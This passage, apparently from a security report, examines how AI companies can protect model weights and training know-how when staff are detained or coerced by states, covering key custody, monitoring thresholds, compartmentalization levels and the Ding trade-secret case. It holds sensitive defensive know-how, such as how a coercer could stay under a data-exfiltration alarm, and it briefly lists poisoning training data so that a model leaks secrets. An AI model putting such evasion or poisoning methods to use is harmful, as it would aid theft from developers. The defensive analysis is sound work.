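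This argument is good for a design that the company can open when it receives a valid order. It is much weaker if independent outsiders hold so many shares that the company cannot comply even when it wants to. It fails when the company is the suspect, because an open order warns the people under investigation. A government with bad intentions can also serve an open order as easily as one with good intentions, so the argument shows that the design is compatible with the rule of law but not that it will stop abuses of it.

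A company can make the complaint much weaker by not putting the records that investigators usually need, such as logs, emails and test results, under the split key, since few criminal inquiries require a copy of the weights. The company can also publish the address of an office that accepts legal orders at any hour. A detained engineer can then tell officers where to send their demand, which helps them more than a refusal and makes it harder for them to justify holding her.

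### What an employer owes its custodians

Because the design protects the company's property partly by leaving employees unable to give in to threats, the company owes them more than ordinary travel insurance. Its first duty is to obtain real consent. Before an engineer accepts a key share or the right to approve requests, the company should explain in writing that people may threaten her for it and may not believe her when she says she cannot help. She should be able to decline without harming her career and without giving a reason, since the reason may be a relative whose situation she would rather not discuss.

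An engineer's consent also requires the company to tell her honestly what it would do if someone detained her and demanded the weights. If it would refuse to trade them for her release, she has to know that before she agrees. A company that hasn't decided should decide before it appoints anyone.

A custodian should have written permission to give in. This can be a short instruction to hand over what she has, not lie about what she can do, and not try to be brave. The company should also promise not to discipline or sue her for anything she reveals under compulsion, so that she doesn't have to choose between obeying her captors and honoring her employment contract. If the design is sound, this permission adds little risk, because the design already allows for her giving in completely.

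Legal support should include a lawyer who acts for the engineer alone, because the company may want to fight an order that she would rather obey. The company should pay for that lawyer and have one available in each country where it sends her. It should also keep ready a signed description of the access system and the name of a senior employee who can testify about it, so that she can prove within hours that she is unable to comply. If a state detains her, her salary should continue, and the person in charge of getting her home should not also be in charge of protecting the weights.

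Finally, a custodian needs a way to step down. Refreshing a key without her share takes little time, so the company can let her leave the role within a day if it keeps trained replacements. Any extra pay for custodians should be small enough that nobody stays for the money after becoming afraid. Stepping down does not immediately remove the danger, because a coercer may not know or believe that she has left. A company that restricts what former custodians may do, as the draft SL5 standard requires, should keep providing them with legal help for at least as long as the restrictions last.

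## Knowledge of how the weights are stored and protected

A custodian who has stepped down, or who is travelling with her access suspended, has no key share to surrender and no login to use, but she still remembers how the system works. If she ran the company's storage, she can tell an interrogator where the copies are, who looks after the keys and what is broken. This information doesn't release the weights by itself, but a state that also has police, courts and hackers would know where to use them.

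### Why this knowledge cannot be split

Secret sharing works because no person needs to know the key. Only machines use it, so a custodian can hold a share for years without learning the whole key. But engineers need to know how the storage system works in order to repair it. When a backup fails at night, an engineer has to know where it was going, which service supplies its key and what else will stop if she restarts it. If the company divided this knowledge among three people so that no part made sense alone, every repair would require all three. After the first few repairs, each of them would know most of it anyway, and they could not delete what they had learned.

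The company can still divide the work so that each engineer knows only part of the system, but this protects much less than splitting a key does. A coercer who obtains two shares of a 3-of-5 key learns nothing about the key, whereas an engineer who knows three of twelve storage sites can reveal all three. Division helps mainly when a coercer needs every piece, and a state looking for a copy of the weights needs only one site.

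A coercer can learn from the engineer's answers which route requires him to compel the fewest people, which an outsider might take months to find out. Her answers do not reduce the number of people he has to compel on any route.

### What an infrastructure engineer can tell

| What she knows | How it helps a state with other means | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites and services hold copies | It knows which building to search and which provider to serve with an order | Keep fewer copies, and assume the state knows the large sites |
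| How keys and backups are organized | It can pick out the machines and people that matter | Give storage and keys to separate teams |
| Who the custodians are | It knows whom to detain or threaten next | Hide names where the work allows |
| What the company monitors | It can keep a theft too small to raise an alarm | Change settings often, and hide some monitoring from most staff |
| Which weaknesses await repair | It may get in without anyone's help | Repair them, which makes the knowledge worthless |

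An engineer forced to reveal where the weights are stored may help an attacker more by disclosing unofficial copies than official ones. RAND warns of copies that the security team has neglected or never knew about, such as backups, files left over from training, or a researcher's copy that was meant to be temporary. Attackers once reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment outside the live service. The engineer who cleans up old storage may be the only person who remembers that such a copy exists.

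Experts also told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets certain people, such as staff in operations or legal, reach all the relevant keys in an emergency or for compliance reasons. It bypasses many other defences, and some of the departments that have it are not very technical. A storage engineer may not have this access herself, but she probably knows who does.

### Planning for an enemy who knows the system

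Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. Knowino's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives a shorter version by the mathematician Claude Shannon: "The enemy knows the system." Cryptographers now use the term "Kerckhoffs's principle" to mean that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. The principle requires designers to plan as if an opponent already had the design, but it does not require them to publish it.

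The third requirement, that users must be able to change the key at will, helps explain why the key is the exception. An army cannot invent a new cipher every time the enemy captures a signals officer, but it can issue a new key. An AI company can ask whether it could change each thing its engineer knows after she had revealed it. The security of the weights should not depend on the secrecy of anything the company could not change.

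Two of Kerckhoffs's requirements conflict with multi-party authorization and split key custody. He wanted a key that people could remember without written notes, and a system that one person could operate. That made sense for an officer sending telegrams from the field. But one person's memory is one of the worst places to keep a key if that person might be compelled to reveal it. Multi-party designs require several people so that compelling one of them is not enough.

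A threshold still protects the weights when a coercer knows about it, since someone who knows that three of five shares open the archive still needs three shares. A hardware cap on outbound data also still works, because knowing the limit does not raise it. But an alarm that goes off when more than 50 gigabytes leave in a day fails against a coercer who knows the figure, who can take 49 gigabytes a day and have a whole 2-terabyte model in 41 days without setting it off.

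Thiergart and colleagues published their draft standard openly, so any intelligence service can read that each weight enclave sits in one facility and that hardware limits what leaves it. They leave the exact limit to each organization. The draft rightly contains little that would help a state take a model.

RAND's benchmarks let a company check whether it follows this principle. From SL3 upward, an elite outside team attacks the system with access to its design and code and an employee's credentials. The company also has to maintain independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. A company worried about compulsion could also let the testers interview a willing storage engineer for a few days before the attack and see how much her answers help them.

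### Unrepaired flaws

No real system is secure against someone who knows everything about it, because part of what he knows is how it is broken. The company can at least keep the list short. Suppose two serious flaws a month turn up at random in the systems around the weights, and each takes 21 days to repair, which is RAND's SL2 deadline for installing security updates on production systems. On average

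2 × 21/30 = 1.4

flaws are open at any moment, and an engineer detained on a random day has none to reveal only about 25% of the time. With the seven-day deadline that SL3 sets for critical updates, the average falls to about 0.5, and she has nothing to reveal about 63% of the time.

These deadlines apply to flaws for which an update already exists. Some flaws stay open much longer because fixing them has serious drawbacks. BREACH, an attack on encrypted web traffic, exploits how compression and encryption interact. Protecting against it made systems noticeably less efficient, and RAND notes that it went without a comprehensive fix for years. The company can only limit who knows about flaws of this kind. SL3 also calls for a risk register, a log of the system's known security risks. Managers need the register, but it may also be the most useful document a coercer could ask about, and an engineer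 repairing one flaw does not have to read about the rest.

### Buildings that a state can seize

On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. RAND cites the case as an example of a military takeover, and warns that encryption alone does not protect data from someone who can reach the machine. An intruder can install a device or program that captures the keys the next time a legitimate user logs in, and can read weights from memory while they are in use, even without the keys.

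A company can't realistically hide a large data centre from the government of the country where it stands, because the site needs power lines, planning permission and a lot of staff. An engineer can add which hall and which racks matter. That would help a raiding party with twenty minutes, but it makes little difference to a government that can occupy the site for as long as it likes. The company's real choice comes earlier, when it decides in which countries to keep usable weights. The single-facility rule in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes that choice more important, because one building may then contain everything needed to run a model.

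### Concealing who the custodians are

Disclosure of custodians' names is harder to remedy, because a company can replace a custodian but cannot undo a state's knowledge of who she is. Thresholds and the placement of shares should therefore keep the key protected even if the coercer has the full list of custodians.

Secrecy still buys something. Suppose a state can reach 40 of the company's employees, two of whom hold the shares it needs. With their names, it detains two people. Without them, if it works through the 40 in random order, it finds the second holder on average after

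2 × 41/3 ≈ 27

detentions, and somebody will notice long before that. The drawback is that about 25 of the 27 have nothing to give, and their captors may not believe them. The protection also disappears once the state detains anyone who knows the list.

Hiding an approver's name from the requester is technically fairly easy, because the machine that checks approvals needs only public keys. But the approver has to know who is asking in order to judge whether the request makes sense, so only the approver's name should be hidden. The two must then give up the direct phone call between them or have a third person make it. Someone also has to appoint and train the custodians and track their travel, so at least two or three people will know all the names. Those people need the same protection as the custodians.

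Custodians' everyday work makes them easy to identify. Under the draft SL5 standard, they must escort everyone else who enters the protected areas, so any visiting technician can see who they are. RAND's SL5 benchmark gives security guards to people with access to sensitive material, which makes those people safer but may also identify them. Concealment works best for the holders of archive shares because they may have no visible duties for months at a time.

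### Leaving less to tell

Keeping fewer copies is the best of the remedies, because deleting a copy removes both a route to the weights and a fact that someone could be forced to reveal. At SL3, RAND wants weights kept in a small number of centrally managed locations, where researchers cannot simply make another copy. It also caps the number of people at 100 for flexible access with limited output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network and 20 for making copies. Some of the experts it consulted thought that weights cannot be secure unless the total number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Whoever is right, the caps also help against compulsion, because people who never handle the weights have less to reveal about them.

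If separate teams handle storage and keys, one engineer can reveal where the encrypted files are and another can reveal how the company guards the keys, but neither can reveal both. Maintaining this separation takes little effort for archives, which seldom need attention. It tends to fail in a live service, where an outage may involve both teams and the review afterwards tells each team what the other knows. The system's architects and the head of security will know both halves regardless. If the two teams work in the same office, a local government can question one person from each on the same day.

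The company can make some of what engineers know go out of date by having software replace service addresses, access paths and alarm settings on a schedule. Engineers then look up the current settings instead of remembering them. If the company replaces each setting every 30 days on staggered dates, about two-thirds of the settings an engineer saw just before a trip are still valid ten days into it, whereas none are if it replaces them weekly. The engineer will still know how the parts of the system fit together, and frequent changes cause outages.

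RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights, which deters dishonest employees. At SL4, it also recommends hiding some of the monitoring systems from most staff. It suggests honeypots too, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when anyone opens it, though many of its experts thought honeypots ineffective. Honeypots may work better against compulsion, because an engineer who does not know that a copy is fake will direct officers to it in good faith. But the officers may then think she tricked them. A company that uses decoys should at least warn its custodians that decoys exist, so that an engineer can tell the officers she does not know which copies are real.

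The SL5 benchmarks rule out any backup method for recovering a lost key. This is harsh on anyone who loses one, but it also means that an engineer has no such method to reveal under questioning.

### A week of questioning

Suppose officers detain a storage engineer at an airport on a Monday morning and question her for a week. Her company suspended her access before the trip, so she can tell them what she knows but cannot log in for them. She gives in after 12 hours and tells them everything she knows. After 24 hours, she has missed a daily check-in, and the company concludes that something is wrong.

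| How soon the company can change it | What she has told them |
|---|---|
| Within hours | Service addresses, alarm settings, the dates of planned transfers, the on-call rota, and a flaw in a service that the company can switch off |
| Within months | Flaws that need new software, the site of an archived copy, and which people are custodians, if the company has to train replacements |
| Not at all | Where the large data centres are, the general design, colleagues' habits, and the names and families of the custodians she knew |

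The company should first warn the custodians she could have named and suspend the shares of any who are travelling. It can then postpone the planned transfers and switch off the flawed service, both of which are easy to reverse. If the company notices her absence after 12 hours and takes another six to change the alarm settings, the officers have 18 hours in which her account of the settings is accurate. A seven-day repair gives them seven and a half days, and moving an archive over 60 days gives them about 60 and a half. Noticing her absence 12 hours sooner would cut the first period from 18 hours to six but make almost no difference to the last.

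Better facilities and hardware can't help on this timescale because they take years to plan, which is why Thiergart and colleagues put them first in their draft. Their task force aims to let a developer activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and even that requires the developer to have done the slow work beforehand. The draft does provide for suspending access as soon as signs of risk emerge. A missed check-in should count as one of those signs and trigger the quick changes as well as the suspension.

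To act within hours, the company needs a list, written in advance, of what each role knows and who can change those details. The list is a guide to the system, so very few people should be able to open it. The company can practise making the changes whenever a storage engineer resigns, since she leaves with the same knowledge. Regular practice also makes false alarms easier to handle, and there will be many because people lose their phones and miss flights.

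The quick changes can put the engineer at risk, because officers who try an address she gave them and find nothing there may conclude that she lied. The company can lower this risk by stating publicly, before anyone travels, that it changes such details whenever a member of staff goes missing. She can then point to a policy that was public before she was detained.

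## Know-how about building models

A researcher can tell officers how her company trains its models even if she has no access to the weights, and their government may be able to use what she says to build a comparable model of its own. The company cannot make this information out of date, because the method works for anyone who knows it. If a storage engineer tells officers where the weights are, the company can still move some copies and change the alarms.

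### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them cheaper to train. The definition excludes weights and raw data. It also excludes public knowledge, such as the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, unless a company has a proprietary way of carrying it out.

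Insights can concern any stage of a model's life. These examples are all public now, but each was once new.

| Stage | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | Mixture of experts | Activates only a few parts of the model for each piece of text, which saves computation |
| After training | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful |
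| While the model is running | Quantization | Stores each weight less precisely, so that the model needs less memory |

A valuable insight can be very short. In 2022 DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, published a result on how best to use a fixed amount of computation for training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an individual weight) for each token of training text. DeepMind had trained an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10²³ operations. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla took about as much computation to train, but it did better on most tests and needed much less computation to run. The lesson was to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which anyone at DeepMind who knew it could have passed on in one sentence before publication.

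### Two terabytes and three kilobytes

A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes. A page describing a training idea has about 3,000 characters, or 3 kilobytes, so the model is nearly 700 million times as large as the page. Someone could read the page aloud in less than four minutes.

Some know-how is much larger, such as a complete training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes, which fits on any phone but is far too much to memorize. A researcher without her laptop could still describe how the pipeline works and which parts mattered most, and a skilled team could then write its own version.

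None of the access designs for weights prevents a researcher from being compelled to reveal what she knows about building models. She can answer questions without anyone's approval, and neither special hardware nor a suspended account can stop her. A one-page description would pass through a cap on outbound data in a few milliseconds.

The draft SL5 standard reflects this difference. Thiergart and colleagues include AI research and software among the assets to protect, but they put the tightest controls around the weights. AI models run research experiments outside the weight enclaves, in a wider protected network that may extend to remote offices. How secure a company's facilities must be depends partly on whether it also wants to prevent the theft of algorithms.

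### RAND's study of insight security

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends RAND's 2024 work on model weights to know-how. It drew on 20 experts, almost all of them security specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part remotely in their own time. Participants rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker and how well the defences worked. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels of defence that were too weak or too strong, then interviewed eight experts to check the findings. The results are the informed opinions of a small group rather than measurements of how often each attack succeeds.

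The study lists 44 ways of obtaining insights, of which 38 come from the earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones depend on what people say or on what others can see and hear:

- drawing secrets out of someone in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting a camera or microphone inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder.

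The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Stealing information by looking over someone's shoulder can be easy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers obtained sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes.

Workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, meaning the collection of secrets from people. They were especially concerned about employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or party. The list has no separate entry for a legal order to an employee, and the closest entry is extortion. Compelled disclosure is presumably much rarer than careless talk, but it could yield more from each person because an interrogator can ask follow-up questions for days.

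According to the study, four properties affect how hard an insight is to guard: its size and complexity, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can detect it by observing the product. The first two matter most for compelled disclosure, since they determine how much of the insight one person can explain and how many people could explain it. The insight's value to a thief depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it remains useful.

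The most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Almost all large language models use a design called the transformer, and workshop participants thought an idea as compact as its central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. A company therefore cannot rely on protecting only a few large files.

### Compartments, level by level

A company cannot stop a detained researcher from talking, so it has to limit what she knows. Compartmentalization does this by giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. The experts strongly agreed that protecting insights depends on compartmentalization, which becomes stricter as the study's five insight security levels rise.

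Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company. One team has a recipe for training models with much less computation than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on another team, has to decide which training data to prioritize, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | How the company divides knowledge | What Chen learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It does not, so any employee who can log in can read any team's work | The full recipe |
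| 2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | A summary from the recipe team's leader |
| 3 | Formal compartments have membership lists, and software enforces them | A summary without the actual techniques or settings |
| 4 | Each compartment also has its own encryption keys | A similar summary, in a copy traceable to her |
| 5 | The top compartments also have separate buildings and separate staff | A similar summary, but not who works on the recipe |

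Level 2 costs little because it relies on managers' judgment. At level 3, each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company monitors what passes between compartments. An employee who keeps asking for other teams' secrets should trigger an alert.

At level 4, two members of the recipe compartment must approve the summary before Chen receives it. Someone who takes over every server in her compartment still cannot decrypt the recipe. The operating system tracks documents she derives from the summary and restricts where she can send them. The company may give different people slightly different versions of a recipe, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it.

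At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one compartment or a few closely related ones. Moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Two people carry data between buildings on physical media, and staff may have to live on or next to the site.

If officers detain Chen abroad, she can explain the whole recipe at level 1, only a summary at level 2, and a less revealing summary at level 3. Level 4 adds very little in her case, because encryption, tracking and traceable copies protect files and she has none with her. Level 5 helps again, since she cannot name the recipe's developers and is unlikely to know the secrets of an unrelated compartment. But the researchers who developed the recipe can explain it just as well at level 5 as at level 1.

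Someone also has to decide which techniques go into the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in single compartments is especially hard in AI research, which often combines insights from several areas. If one research director knows what every compartment has found, someone could get the main ideas from all of them by compelling that director. Dividing the director's job would reduce this danger but leave nobody able to judge the model as a whole.

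AI tools can undo the separation too. A coding assistant that can search the company's entire codebase may suggest another team's secret technique to a researcher who has no right to see it. Level 4 bars developers working on sensitive insights from using assistants that send data to outside vendors. An assistant running inside the company also needs limits, and the simplest is to give it only the access its user has.

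### What the higher levels cost

At level 1, Chen reads the recipe herself. At level 5, her request goes through administrators who cannot see the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and others carry it to her building. If the summary doesn't answer her question, she has to start again. A company that makes hundreds of such decisions a month would lose a lot of research time or make some of them with less information.

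Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden and think many AI companies may already meet them. Level 3 noticeably restricts daily work but resembles what defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organization operates. At level 5, security rules apply without exception, even when critical systems are down. The secure buildings can take years to build and accredit.

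The experts largely agreed on the lower levels and on the importance of personnel security. Besides productivity, they disagreed about physical protection. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic emissions were worth the money, whereas most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states. This dispute matters less for compulsion, because soundproofing an office doesn't protect what an employee says under interrogation elsewhere. A company mainly worried about detained employees would gain more by limiting who learns each secret than by shielding the building.

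### How far a compartment works like a key share

Dividing a training method among teams protects less than splitting a key because, as with the storage system, each part is useful alone. Suppose three teams each know one technique that divides the cost of training by 1.5, and the benefits multiply. All three techniques together divide the cost by about 3.4. A coercer who compels one researcher gets one technique, which still divides the cost by 1.5.

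The gain can also be expressed as time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a factor of 1.5 is worth

8 × log₂ 1.5 ≈ 4.7 months

of the field's ordinary progress, and all three techniques are worth about 14 months. Compartmentalization has reduced the loss from one compelled researcher by two-thirds, which is a real benefit, but there is no threshold below which the loss is zero.

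Some techniques work only in combination. For example, a number format that takes less compute might make training unstable unless the company also uses a particular stabilizing method. If one team knows only the format and another knows only the method, each secret is of little use alone, like a key share. But the two teams probably had to work together to combine them, so each is likely to know something about the other's part.

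A company also cannot revoke knowledge the way it can revoke a key share. A researcher who changes compartments or leaves the company still remembers what she learned. A confidentiality agreement gives her a legal reason to stay silent, but it will do little if someone threatens her family. A cooling-off period helps only if the knowledge goes out of date during that time.

Fragments of know-how also make it easier to guess the rest. Suppose a state's researchers have 20 plausible ideas for improving their training, only one of which works. Testing them in random order takes 10.5 attempts on average. If a detained researcher can rule out 10 of them because her company tried them without success, the average falls to 5.5, even though she doesn't know which one works. Even Chen's summary could be a clue, because a recipe that depends on a certain kind of data may work in only a few ways.

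This makes compelled disclosure of know-how particularly hard on the person questioned. Unlike a custodian who has surrendered her only key share, a researcher cannot show that she has nothing left to give. The membership lists that companies keep from level 3 upward could support her claim that she never had access to a particular secret, but they also show which others she could access.

### How much a leaked idea is worth

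A single leaked insight is probably worth little in many cases, because researchers publish, change jobs and work on the same problems, so competitors may soon find the idea themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, though others may do so for years. Suppose a state compels a researcher to reveal a technique and then needs five months to make it work. The state gains a seven-month lead if rivals would otherwise have found the technique in 12 months, and no lead if they would have found it in four.

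A state also needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use the idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs but much more in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. An organization with a small cluster might try a stolen technique, see almost no improvement and conclude that the researcher had lied.

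The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows that good algorithms can get more out of limited hardware but do not replace it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computation and budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of one final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, but analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

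The case for taking leaks seriously grew stronger in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

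An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 30,000 of these chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 97 days. A cluster of that size is beyond most criminals but within reach of a determined major state. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that such low figures undermine plans to let algorithms spread freely while monitoring large computing clusters. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have needed more.

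A better training method can improve every model that someone who steals it goes on to build, while stolen weights provide only one model, which will eventually become obsolete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who obtained it before publication could have made every language model they built afterward considerably more useful.

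These arguments are compatible, because progress can depend mostly on algorithms even if each idea matters little. Anthropic's gains presumably came from many improvements by many people, and one researcher may know only a few of them well. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a state with stolen ideas but little hardware would struggle to develop them further. The need for hardware protects well against a criminal gang, but much less against the states most likely to detain an AI researcher for what she knows, since several of them have large clusters and capable engineers. Against those states, a company has to rely more on limiting what each person knows and on developing new techniques before the old ones spread.

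### The Ding case and China's travel limits

The best-documented theft of AI know-how involved no compulsion. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material included hardware blueprints and details of the software Google uses to train large language models. Prosecutors said he copied text into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

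In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as intended to benefit China. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, finding "no indication" that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

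Ding's case shows how little data valuable know-how can occupy. At 3 kilobytes a page, the text of 2,000 pages would come to 6 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a large model's weights. The case also shows how hard a leak is to reverse. Google detected the theft and helped to convict him, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that "the material is still gone". A detained researcher who only talks would not even leave a record of copied files. Because Ding chose to take the documents, his case is not evidence of how often states compel engineers or how much they learn.

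In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information or that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips. Around the same time, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek had restricted foreign travel for some staff and that some had to hand in their passports.

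These reports describe precautions and don't identify anyone whom a foreign government forced to disclose a training method. They suggest that Chinese officials think researchers' knowledge is worth protecting even when their devices stay at home. Keeping researchers in the country protects that knowledge from foreign border officers more reliably than sending them abroad with empty laptops. But it also keeps them within reach of their own government, and a researcher without a passport cannot leave if that government starts making demands.
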